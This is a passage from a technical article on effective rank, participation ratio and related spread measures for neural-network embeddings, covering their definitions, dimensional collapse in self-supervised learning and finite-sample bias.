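# Effective rank and participation ratio as measures of embedding spread, and what they say about frozen-feature accuracy

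## Embeddings, their covariance spectrum and the tests run on frozen features

Effective rank and participation ratio measure how widely a set of embeddings spreads. An embedding is the vector that a trained neural network outputs for one input, such as a photograph or a sentence. Each measure reduces the spread of thousands of these vectors to a single number, roughly the count of directions in which they vary. The number is near 1 when the embeddings vary along one line and near the full dimension of the space when they vary about equally in every direction. Neither calculation needs labels, the human-supplied answers (such as "cat" or "lorry") that most tests of a network depend on.

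Researchers use effective rank and participation ratio for two purposes. One is to detect when a training run has gone wrong, so that the network's outputs barely differ between inputs or differ in only a few directions. The other, more ambitious purpose is to predict which of several frozen networks will do best with a simple classifier on top. Success at the first is weak evidence for the second. Embeddings confined to a few directions may well work badly, but more spread may not be better once a network is past that point.

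### The covariance spectrum

An embedding matrix has N rows and d columns, where each row holds the d numbers a network outputs for one of N inputs. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, d is 2048. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space, so the matrix is a cloud of N points.

Centring subtracts each column's mean from that column, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin without changing its shape. If X is the centred matrix, the covariance matrix is XᵀX / (N − 1), a d-by-d table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that each eigenvalue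 equals the variance along its direction, and that the eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the original features. The full list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum.

In a round two-dimensional cloud whose features are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, both covariance eigenvalues are 1. Stretching the cloud along one diagonal and squeezing it along the other can raise the correlation to 0.9 while keeping each feature's variance at 1. The eigenvalues are then 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variance lies along one line. Checking each feature's variance separately would not reveal this change. Rotating the cloud leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and doubling its size multiplies them all by four without changing their shares of the total. Rescaling only one feature does change those shares.

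Many papers start from the singular values of the embedding matrix instead of the covariance eigenvalues. After centring, each eigenvalue equals the squared singular value divided by N − 1. Some papers divide by N, which doesn't change any measure that depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total. Because of the squaring, however, the same formula gives a more even-looking result for singular values than for eigenvalues. In the stretched cloud, the ratio is 19 to 1 for the eigenvalues and about 4.4 to 1 for the singular values.

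Centring also affects both measures. If the round cloud is shifted so that its mean is at (10, 0) and the data are not centred, the two eigenvalues are about 101 and 1. The cloud is still round, and the first eigenvalue is large only because the cloud is far from the origin. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the outputs of language models are, centres its embeddings before computing either measure, because the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the centred and uncentred versions often have many similar eigenvalues. Even then, one very large eigenvalue is enough to pull both measures down.

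The number of inputs also limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero, regardless of the network. N centred points span at most N − 1 directions, so 500 inputs to a network with 2048-dimensional embeddings give a covariance spectrum with at least 1549 zeros.

### Self-supervised training and how it collapses

Much of the interest in these measures comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. In its common form, the training program makes two altered copies of a photograph, called views, by cropping it at random and shifting its colours. Both views pass through a large network, called the encoder or backbone, and then through a projector, a small network of two or three layers. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs for the two views agree. Developers usually discard the projector after training and use the encoder's output for later tasks. *LiDAR* (Thilak,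 Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes some newer methods that hide parts of the image instead of altering it.

Spread can be measured on the encoder features or on the projector outputs, and a result for one need not hold for the other. Papers differ in which they measure and what they call them. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), the best-known proposal for judging training runs by their spread, measures projector outputs, which it calls "embeddings", and calls encoder features "representations". *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) had to use encoder features for its 260 vision models because public repositories typically provide only the backbone. *PEIRA* (2026), which introduces a newer training method, tracks effective rank on both the 2048-dimensional encoder features and the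 256-dimensional projector outputs.

A network can make its outputs for different views of an image agree by outputting the same vector for every input, so every method needs a way to prevent this. Contrastive methods, of which SimCLR is the standard example, push apart the outputs for different images. Other methods standardise the outputs, penalise redundancy between their dimensions, or treat the two branches of the network differently.

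When the counterweight fails altogether, the embeddings undergo complete collapse, where they are all equal and every eigenvalue is zero. In dimensional collapse, which is partial, the embeddings still differ, but along far fewer directions than the space offers. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew attention to dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained an encoder and projector only to bring two views together, and gave the projector two outputs so that they could plot them. The outputs shrank to a point. When they added a layer that forces each output to have unit variance, the outputs formed a line. A layer that also removes the correlation between outputs produced a well-spread cloud. They then repeated the comparison with 128 outputs, and measured accuracy with a linear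 classifier each time.

| Layer added to the projector | Shape with 2 outputs | Accuracy, 2 outputs | Accuracy, 128 outputs | Average correlation, 128 outputs | Training loss, 128 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Point | 28.56% | 35.44% | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Equal variances | Line | 69.52% | 70.85% | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Equal variances, no correlation | Spread cloud | 72.45% | 84.41% | 0.00 | 39.04 |

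In the two-output version, accuracy rose by 41 percentage points when the outputs spread from a single point to a line, and by only three more when they spread from a line to a cloud. With 128 outputs, where a line leaves far more of the space unused, the second step added nearly 14 percentage points. A classifier given constant vectors could only guess, with 10% accuracy, so the encoder features in the first row cannot have collapsed as thoroughly as the projector outputs did. The experiment is good evidence that severe collapse lowers accuracy, but it has little bearing on moderate differences in spread. It compares extremes, and each added layer changes the whole course of training as well as the final spectrum.

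One might expect contrastive training to be immune, since it pushes different images apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, found otherwise. They trained SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and computed the covariance spectrum of its 128 projector outputs on the validation images. A number of the eigenvalues had dropped to practically zero. (They plot "singular values", but of the covariance matrix, and those are its eigenvalues.)

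Jing and colleagues offer two explanations for dimensional collapse, both proved for linear networks. In a single layer with weights W, training follows dW/dt = WX, where X is a weighted covariance of the data minus a weighted covariance of the changes introduced by augmentation. With X held fixed, the solution is W(0)·exp(Xt). If augmentation adds more variance in some direction than the data contain, X has a negative eigenvalue, and the weights along the corresponding eigenvector decay exponentially. The second explanation doesn't require strong augmentation, only more than one layer. In a two-layer linear network whose layers are aligned, each singular value of a weight matrix grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so those that start small fall further behind. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the encoder.

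A projector does seem to protect the encoder's features from collapse. When SimCLR was trained without one, the 2048 encoder features collapsed, and a linear classifier on them reached 51.5% on ImageNet, against 61.1% with a one-layer linear projector and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one. Collapse may not explain all of that 15-point difference, because a projector has other effects as well. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with VICReg, a method that regularises the covariance directly. Using a separately trained network to keep the content of the two views consistent raised accuracy from 50.1% to 56.4% without a projector, but only from 68.9% to 69.5% with one. A projector therefore probably also helps by making training more tolerant of pairs of views whose content doesn't match, which has no obvious connection with spread.

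### Linear probes, nearest neighbours and rank correlation

The accuracies above come from a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, passes labelled images through it, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting features. The classifier computes one weighted sum of the features per class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Its accuracy on held-out images measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes.

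Training a linear classifier on frozen features usually takes a lot of compute. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) trains its classifier for 100 epochs and crops and flips the images afresh each time, so the encoder has to process every image again in every epoch. On ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that comes to about 128 million passes through the network. Arputharaj and colleagues need only one pass over the images because their classifier has a closed-form solution, W = (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹XᵀY. X holds the features, with each row scaled to unit length, Y marks the correct class of each image with a 1, I is the identity matrix, and c = 0.001 keeps the calculation stable.

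The nearest-neighbour test also needs only one pass, as *Global-Local Self-Distillation for Visual Representation Learning* (2022) notes in comparing the two tests. The experimenter stores the features of all the training images, and each test image takes the label of the closest one, or the majority label among the k closest. Nothing is trained, but the experimenter still has to choose settings such as k. Arputharaj and colleagues use k = 1, the multi-task paper reports the better result from k = 10 and k = 20, and Garrido and colleagues report the best of 36 combinations of k and a temperature setting.

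Linear probe accuracy depends on whether classes are linearly separable across the whole set of embeddings, while nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on which embeddings lie close together. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, ran both tests on 26 self-supervised models and got almost the same ranking on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.99. ImageNet accuracy also predicted the rankings on other datasets fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.85 for either test.

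The 0.99 figure, however, is for normalised features. Normalising made no significant difference to some models and helped others a great deal, especially those trained by masking parts of the image. Giving every feature the same variance also replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, and the eigenvalues of the two can differ substantially. A spectrum computed on raw features may therefore not describe the features the classifier received.

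Both tests need labels, which new fields of application tend to lack. Garrido and colleagues observe that "self-supervised" methods depend on labels more than the name suggests, since developers choose the settings by watching labelled accuracy. The training loss is no substitute for that accuracy, because in the CIFAR-10 experiment the run with the highest loss was the best of the three and the run with zero loss was the worst. Even where labels exist, Thilak and colleagues argue, testing a general-purpose network on many tasks takes a lot of time and money, and testing it on a few leaves its performance on other tasks uncertain. Measuring spread still requires a pass through the network, so compared with the nearest-neighbour test it mostly saves labels rather than computing.

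Researchers test such a measure by computing it for a set of models whose labelled accuracy they know, then comparing the models' order by the measure with their order by accuracy. They use rank correlation because they don't expect accuracy to rise linearly with spread. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to positions in the two orderings. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that the two orderings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite order. Both run from −1 (exact reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orderings), but their values are not interchangeable. If two orderings of four models differ only by a swap of the last two, rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.67.

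Either coefficient can be high merely because a measure separates collapsed models from healthy ones. Suppose that five of ten models have collapsed, and that both the measure and accuracy rank all five below the healthy ones. If the measure predicts accuracy no better than chance within each group, rho still averages about 0.76 and tau about 0.56, even though the measure would not help a developer choose among the five healthy models.

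## How effective rank and participation ratio are defined

The ordinary rank of a covariance matrix is its number of nonzero eigenvalues. Rank is nearly useless for trained embeddings, because a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the largest one, and rounding error can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive one. Effective rank and participation ratio also count directions, but a direction with little variance adds little to the count.

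Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and any others are zero. The total variance is 8, so the largest direction has a share of 1/2 and each of the other four has a share of 1/8. The rank is 5, but half the variance lies along one direction, so a sensible count of dimensions should be below 5. Different formulas give 4.76, 4.0, 3.2 and 2, and researchers have called each of these an effective rank.

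### Entropy effective rank

The term "effective rank" comes from signal processing, where some problems involve adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient methods cannot minimise rank because it changes in whole steps, so the usual substitute was to minimise the first singular value that should be zero. Roy and Vetterli (2007) point out in *The Effective Rank* that this approach is sensitive to noise, requires knowing the minimum rank in advance and ignores the other singular values. They wanted a smooth quantity that behaves like rank.

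Their definition takes any nonzero matrix A with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_Q, where Q is the smaller of A's two dimensions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂, …, p_Q, and then

erank(A) = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),

with natural logarithms and 0 log 0 counted as 0. The quantity inside the exponential is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are distributed. For k equal shares it is log k, so the exponential turns it back into a count, k.

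Entropy effective rank is this formula applied to the covariance matrix, whose singular values equal its eigenvalues because it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, the entropy is ½ log 2 + 4 × ⅛ log 8 = 2 log 2, so the effective rank is 4.

The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, because the entropy of k nonzero shares is between 0 and log k. It is 1 only if a single singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Scaling, rotating or transposing the whole matrix doesn't change the effective rank. Rescaling a single feature, or adding one feature to another, generally does, although neither changes the ordinary rank. Two sets of embeddings can therefore have very different effective ranks even if they hold the same information, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

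Roy and Vetterli also prove that erank(A + B) ≤ erank(A) + erank(B) when A and B are covariance matrices, but leave open whether this holds for matrices in general. The inequality is useful when embeddings fall into groups, because the covariance of the whole set is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group means. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the pooled responses of 15 language models had a far higher effective rank than the average model's responses or the 15 model means. The inequality limits what the means can add to their own effective rank, so the rest of the excess must come from different models' responses varying in different directions.

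The cloud in the example varies in five directions, but its effective rank is 4.0. Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank using a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell on the "coefficient rate". A random vector from the example has five coefficients, one for each principal direction, with variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If we draw R such vectors independently and form every product that takes one coefficient from each vector, we get 5ᴿ products. Campbell showed that, as R grows, we can discard all but about erankᴿ of them, which is 4ᴿ here, and lose a vanishing fraction of the total variance.

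In the example, when R is large, nearly all the variance is in products that take about half their factors from the largest direction, because that direction has half the variance. Each such product has a share of about (1/2)^(R/2) × (1/8)^(R/2) = 4⁻ᴿ, so about 4ᴿ of them account for nearly all the variance. For R = 10, 4ᴿ is about 1.05 million, while the total number of products, 5ᴿ, is about 9.8 million. The effective rank is therefore an average number of significant directions per vector over a long run of vectors, and it need not correspond to any four particular directions.

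Del Giudice (2020) gives a similar warning about shape in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists. A three-dimensional ellipsoid can have an entropy effective rank of exactly 2 and look nothing like a flat disc. In Del Giudice's drawings, a more disc-like ellipsoid has an effective rank of 2.5.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio squares the sum of the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares:

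PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

In the example, the participation ratio is 8² / (16 + 4) = 64/20 = 3.2. It also equals 1 / Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i. Σ pᵢ² is the chance of picking the same direction twice in two independent random draws, where each direction's probability is its share of the variance. With n equal directions, that chance is 1/n, so the participation ratio is n. In the example, the chance is 1/4 + 4 × 1/64 = 5/16, and its reciprocal is 3.2.

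A second way to write it is

PR = tr(C)² / tr(C²),

where C is the covariance matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Because C is symmetric, tr(C²) is just the sum of the squares of all its entries, so nobody has to compute an eigenvalue. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the participation ratio is 2² / (1 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.81) = 1.10. The eigenvalues, 1.9 and 0.1, give the same answer. (The entropy effective rank of that cloud is 1.22.) The saving in computation is modest when there are many more embeddings than dimensions, since forming C is then the larger part of the work.

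*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) expresses the participation ratio without the covariance matrix, using a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. If k is the inner product of two centred embeddings, the numerator is the square of their average squared length, and the denominator is the average squared inner product between two embeddings drawn independently. A large participation ratio therefore means that two random embeddings tend to be nearly at right angles, with an inner product that is small relative to their lengths.

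The same paper describes the participation ratio as a "softer" lower bound on the rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is n, and shrinking one of the n to zero lowers the ratio smoothly to n − 1. Raising one eigenvalue can lower the ratio much further. If five eigenvalues all equal 1, the ratio is 5. Raising one of them to 4 lowers the ratio to 3.2, and the ratio approaches 1 as that eigenvalue keeps growing.

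The name "participation ratio" comes from physics. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed how the atoms of glass vibrate and found that the vibrations are mostly less extended in space than the wave-like ones of a perfect crystal. The extent of a vibration can be measured by how many atoms take part in it. The formula 1 / Σ pᵢ² gives this number when pᵢ is each atom's share of the vibration instead of each direction's share of the variance.

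Neuroscientists use the participation ratio to count the dimensions of brain activity, with each neuron's firing rate as one coordinate. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2010), in *Inferring Stimulus Selectivity from the Spatial Structure of Neural Network Dynamics*, computed it from the covariance of firing rates in simulated networks of 1000 and 2000 units. Without external input, these networks produced chaotic activity, which had more dimensions when the random connections were stronger. Even with the strong connections they tried, the participation ratio was only about 2% of the number of units. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, credits Bell and Dean with the physics version and cites Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017) among those who applied it to neural representations.

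Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, sought to explain why recordings of neurons often have few dimensions. They averaged activity over many repetitions of a task and treated it as a path through the space of firing rates. During a movement that lasts a time T, the path can turn in a new direction only about once every τ, the time the activity takes to change appreciably. They prove that the dimension is at most proportional to T/τ. If the task is simple enough, recording more neurons adds no dimensions, and only a richer task will. The participation ratio of embeddings likewise depends on both the network and the inputs chosen for it, so a network shown only photographs of dogs may have a low ratio for that reason alone.

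Their reaching task also shows how these measures differ from intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the possibly curved surface on which the points lie. When a monkey reaches in any of several directions, two coordinates (time and angle) fix the average activity, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. But the surface can bend through many dimensions of the space of firing rates, and this bending raises a spectrum-based count. The count can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Points scattered over a flat plane have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but their participation ratio is close to 1 if most of their variance lies along one line.

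### One family, in a fixed order

Stable rank, the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest, is the crudest of the counts. In the example it is 8/4 = 2. It looks like a separate idea, but Del Giudice shows that all three measures belong to one family, which ecologists have long used to count the species in a habitat. A habitat with a hundred species, one of which makes up nearly all the animals, is for many purposes a habitat with one species. The ecologist's effective number of species of order q, known as a Hill number, is

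n_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where pᵢ is the share of species i, or here of direction i. Its logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order q, a generalisation of Shannon's. Raising q gives more weight to the largest shares.

At q = 0 every nonzero share counts as 1, so n₀ is the ordinary rank. At q = 2 the formula gives the participation ratio, 1 / Σ pᵢ². At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, so we take the limit. The logarithm of n_q is log(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q), and its numerator and denominator both go to zero as q approaches 1. The ratio of their derivatives approaches the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, so n₁ is the exponential of this entropy, which is the entropy effective rank. As q goes to infinity only the largest share matters, and n_q approaches the stable rank, 1/p_max.

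For any spectrum at all,

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy effective rank ≤ rank.

The first inequality holds because no share exceeds p_max, so Σ pᵢ² ≤ p_max Σ pᵢ = p_max, and taking reciprocals reverses the inequality. The second follows from Jensen's inequality, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes. Because the logarithm is concave, an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. Weighting each direction by its own share gives Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ≤ log Σ pᵢ², and negating and exponentiating both sides gives the second inequality. The same argument applied to 1/pᵢ gives the third. All four numbers are equal if and only if the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Since Σ pᵢ² is at least p_max², the participation ratio also never exceeds the square of the stable rank.

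These measures can differ widely on real data. Del Giudice computed them from the correlation matrix of a 30-scale personality questionnaire with 617,180 American respondents. The entropy effective rank was 17.5, the participation ratio was 10.8 and the stable rank was 4.4.

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* points out that when eigenvalues follow the same smooth decay curve, differing only in its width, the participation ratio and the entropy effective rank are each a constant times that width. For exponential decay, λᵢ proportional to exp(−i/w) with w large, the stable rank is about w, the participation ratio about 2w and the entropy effective rank about 2.72w. All three would put a set of models with such spectra in the same order, so the gap between the measures would not matter to someone who only wants that order.

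The two measures may disagree when spectra have different shapes. The table compares the running example with a second spectrum, 2, 2, 2, 1, which has fewer directions but spreads variance more evenly across them.

| Measure | Order q | Spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Spectrum 2, 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| RankMe (centred data) | 1, on singular values | 4.76 | 3.96 |
| Entropy effective rank | 1 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
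| Participation ratio | 2 | 3.20 | 3.77 |
| Stable rank | ∞ | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The first set of embeddings has the higher entropy effective rank, but the second has the higher participation ratio, so the measures disagree about which is more spread out. Both answers are valid because the measures differ in how heavily they penalize one dominant direction. A paper that reports only one of them implicitly chooses how heavy that penalty should be.

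Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. For example, the spectra 2, 2 and 2, 1, 1 both have a stable rank of 2, although the second has an extra direction. *BenchScope* (2026), which counts how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, uses the participation ratio because overcounting would give false confidence in the benchmarks' breadth. That reason suits *BenchScope*'s purpose but doesn't apply to predicting frozen-feature accuracy, where only a comparison with measured accuracy can show which order works best.

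### What papers mean by "effective rank"

Researchers in several fields came up with these formulas separately. Del Giudice found the entropy version under the names "information dimension", "effective rank" and "effective dimensionality", and the participation ratio under the name "effective number of uncorrelated measurements". *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) calls the entropy version "effective dimension" and credits it to the ecologist Hill, whose 1973 paper came well before Roy and Vetterli's.

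Papers use "effective rank" for several different formulas, which can lead to mistakes. Balduzzi uses it for the participation ratio. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses it for three quantities in the same appendix: an entropy-based measure, the stable rank, and the number of leading directions needed to reach a chosen fraction of the total variance. For the spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, this last count is 1 if the fraction is 50%, 4 if it is 80% and 5 if it is 90%, so it means little unless the paper states the fraction. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) uses the symbol r_eff for the stable rank, which is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, and reports the entropy effective rank under another symbol.

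For embeddings, the most important confusion is between eigenvalues and singular values, because the same formula is used for both. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), a study of brain scans, computes the entropy from the eigenvalues of a centred covariance matrix. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe from the singular values of the embedding matrix. Roy and Vetterli's definition covers any matrix, so it can be applied to either the covariance matrix or the embedding matrix.

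With centred data, the singular values in the example are proportional to 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so one share is 1/3 and the other four are 1/6 each. The entropy is ⅓ log 3 + ⅔ log 6 = 1.561, which gives an entropy count of 4.76, compared with 4.0 for the eigenvalues. The count from the singular values is never lower than the count from the eigenvalues. By the ordering of the Hill numbers, the entropy count of the singular values is at least their participation ratio, (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ². That ratio equals the Hill number of order ½ of the eigenvalue shares, which is at least the entropy count of the eigenvalues. In the example, these three numbers are 4.76, 4.5 and 4.0. For an exponentially decaying spectrum, RankMe on centred data is exactly twice the entropy effective rank in the limit of large w.

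So RankMe gives weak directions more weight than the entropy effective rank does. It also can't be interpreted in terms of Campbell's coefficient rate for the actual embeddings. Roy and Vetterli's argument concerns random vectors whose variances are the singular values of A. If A is the covariance matrix, those are the variances of the embeddings. If A is the embedding matrix, the singular values are proportional to the embeddings' standard deviations, so the result describes a distribution whose variance is spread more evenly across directions than that of the embeddings. This doesn't count against RankMe as a practical score, but a RankMe of 500 does not mean that 500 directions hold nearly all the variance.

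A similar mistake is possible with stable rank, which is usually defined for a matrix as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the embedding matrix, this gives 8/4 = 2, as above. Using the covariance matrix by mistake squares the eigenvalues again and gives 20/16 = 1.25.

Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERSCOPE*, avoid the ambiguity by reporting RankMe and a "covariance effective rank" as separate measures of the layers of seven video and multimodal models. Besides the squaring, the two measures differ in preprocessing, because they centre every feature and scale it to unit variance for the covariance version but not for RankMe.

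### Centring, scaling and RankMe's added constant

Garrido and colleagues define RankMe without centring the embeddings, so the mean embedding counts towards the spread. If the embeddings in the example have a mean of length 10 along one of the directions with variance 1, the eigenvalues of the uncentred matrix (dividing by N) are 101, 4, 1, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Centred | Not centred |
|---|---|---|
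| RankMe's formula | 4.76 | 2.94 |
| Entropy effective rank | 4.00 | 1.37 |
| Participation ratio | 3.20 | 1.14 |
| Stable rank | 2.00 | 1.07 |

The cloud has the same shape in both columns. The mean distorts RankMe least because the square root reduces the mean's contribution from 101 to about 10, which may be one reason RankMe is usable without centring. The participation ratio squares the contribution, so the mean determines almost all of its value. A short mean can have the opposite effect. If it has length 1 and points in a direction in which the embeddings do not otherwise vary, it counts as a sixth direction and raises the entropy effective rank from 4.0 to 4.86.

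There is a good argument for centring the embeddings when the goal is to predict accuracy. A linear probe with an intercept can cancel any shift of the whole cloud, and a shift leaves the Euclidean distances between embeddings unchanged, so the position of the mean need not affect a linear probe or a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses those distances. It does affect a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares embeddings by angle. An uncentred measure can rank two networks differently merely because one has a longer mean. However, leaving out the centring doesn't always change the result of a comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested whether rewording a prompt makes language models' answers more varied. Without centring, both measures gave lower values, but every rewording still scored higher than the original prompt, both within single models and in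 the pooled responses.

Scaling each feature to unit variance, as Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues do, can change the measures a great deal or not at all, depending on why the eigenvalues are unequal. Five uncorrelated features with variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have eigenvalues equal to those variances. Scaling makes all five variances 1, and every measure then gives 5. Five features that each have variance 1.6 and a correlation of 0.375 with one another have the same eigenvalues, but scaling them leaves each eigenvalue's share of the total unchanged, so the entropy effective rank stays at 4.0. Del Giudice advises scaling when the units are arbitrary and thinking about whether to scale when they are not. It is hard to say which case applies to a neural network's features, because training produces their scales, and those scales affect the distances that a nearest-neighbour classifier uses.

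In RankMe, Garrido and colleagues add a small constant ε to each share after dividing by the sum, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The shares then add up to slightly more than 1, which hardly matters at 10⁻⁷, the value they give as typical for 32-bit arithmetic. In the example, this changes 4.76 by about two millionths. The effect is largest when most singular values are zero. For 2048-dimensional embeddings that all lie on one line through the origin, the true value is 1, but the formula gives 1.003 with ε = 10⁻⁷ and 1.27 with ε = 10⁻⁵. It is therefore worth checking ε when comparing published values for very collapsed networks.

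The constant does not help when every singular value is zero, because it is added after dividing by their sum. This rarely happens with uncentred data. If a network outputs the same nonzero vector for every input, the embedding matrix has one nonzero singular value and RankMe is 1, the same as for embeddings that differ only in length. Centring this matrix makes every entry zero, so entropy effective rank and participation ratio are both undefined, although Balduzzi's definition sets the participation ratio to 0.

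## How many samples an estimate needs

Effective rank and participation ratio are meant to describe all the embeddings a network would produce for some kind of input, but researchers compute them from a finite sample, usually by putting the sample's eigenvalues into the formulas. This plug-in method underestimates spread because a sample's spectrum tends to be more uneven than the true one. Averaging over many samples of the same size doesn't remove the error.

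Sample eigenvalues are more uneven than the true ones because the principal directions are estimated from the same sample as the variances. The sample variance along the true first principal direction is correct on average. But the largest sample eigenvalue is the variance along whichever direction varies most in the sample, so on average it is at least as large as the true one and usually larger. The same argument applies to the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, for any k. Since the total variance is correct on average, the smaller eigenvalues tend to be too small.

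### Measuring a thousand equal directions

The error is easiest to calculate for isotropic Gaussian data, where the d features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Every true eigenvalue is 1, so every measure of spread should give d. But for large d and N, the sample eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))². With 1,000 features, that range is about 0.47 to 1.73 for 10,000 samples and 0 to 4 for 1,000 samples.

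For isotropic data, the average squared length of an embedding and the average squared inner product of two independent embeddings are both d, so the true participation ratio is d²/d = d. The plug-in method, however, averages the squared inner product over all N² pairs in the sample, and N of those pair an embedding with itself. The inner product of an embedding with itself is its squared length, about d, and the square of that is about d². The denominator therefore rises from d to about d + d²/N, which gives

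measured PR ≈ d² / (d + d²/N) = d / (1 + d/N).

With 1,000 samples, a true participation ratio of 1,000 produces an estimate of about 500. The estimate is low because its denominator includes each sample paired with itself. These self-pairs are only one in a thousand of all pairs, but they make up half the denominator. Getting within 5% of the true value takes 19,000 samples.

The other measures have the same bias to different degrees. For N ≥ d, random matrix theory gives an entropy effective rank of about d·exp(−d/2N). The table shows each measure's estimate for isotropic data with 1,000 dimensions.

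| Samples | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 607 | 805 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 951 | 987 |
| 25,600 | 962 | 981 | 995 |

### When the features are a sample too

Neuroscientists have a further problem, because they record only some of the neurons in a brain region. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for N inputs and Q recorded neurons:

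1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/Q + 1/true.

The true participation ratio is the value with unlimited inputs and unlimited neurons. The reciprocal of the measured ratio is about the sum of the reciprocals of the true ratio, the number of neurons and the number of inputs, so the smallest of these three numbers affects the measured ratio most. If the true ratio is 50, a recording of 100 neurons responding to 200 images gives about 29.

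The rule assumes that N, Q and the true ratio are large, that the data are centred, and that the overall size of responses is about the same across inputs and across neurons. When the embeddings differ in length, Chun and colleagues replace N with Nψ, where ψ is the square of the average squared length, divided by the average fourth power of the length. If all the embeddings are equally long, ψ is 1. If a quarter of them are equally long and the rest have lengths close to zero, ψ is 0.25, so 1,000 inputs count as only 250.

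Measuring two networks with different numbers of inputs can reverse their order. Suppose their true participation ratios are 500 and 1,000, and every feature is observed. With 1,000 inputs each, the measured ratios are about 333 and 500, so the gap shrinks but the order is right. With 5,000 inputs for the first network and 500 for the second, the measured ratios are about 455 and 333, and the order is wrong. The order can also be wrong at equal N. If the second network has ψ = 0.25, then 1,000 inputs give it a measured ratio of only 200, below the first network's 333.

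The 1/Q term is needed only when the measured features are a sample from a larger set, such as a random subset of a network's features measured to save memory. A linear probe on ResNet-50 receives exactly 2048 features, all of which can be observed, so the term should be left out. Correcting for unseen features would describe a hypothetical, much wider network. For independent features with equal variance, the corrected value is infinite, because each new feature adds a new direction.

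### Correcting the participation ratio

Since the bias comes from pairing embeddings with themselves, Chun and colleagues average only over different embeddings. If the embeddings have mean zero and every feature is observed, their method reduces to

corrected PR = [(Σ‖xᵢ‖²)² − Σ‖xᵢ‖⁴] / [‖XᵀX‖² − Σ‖xᵢ‖⁴],

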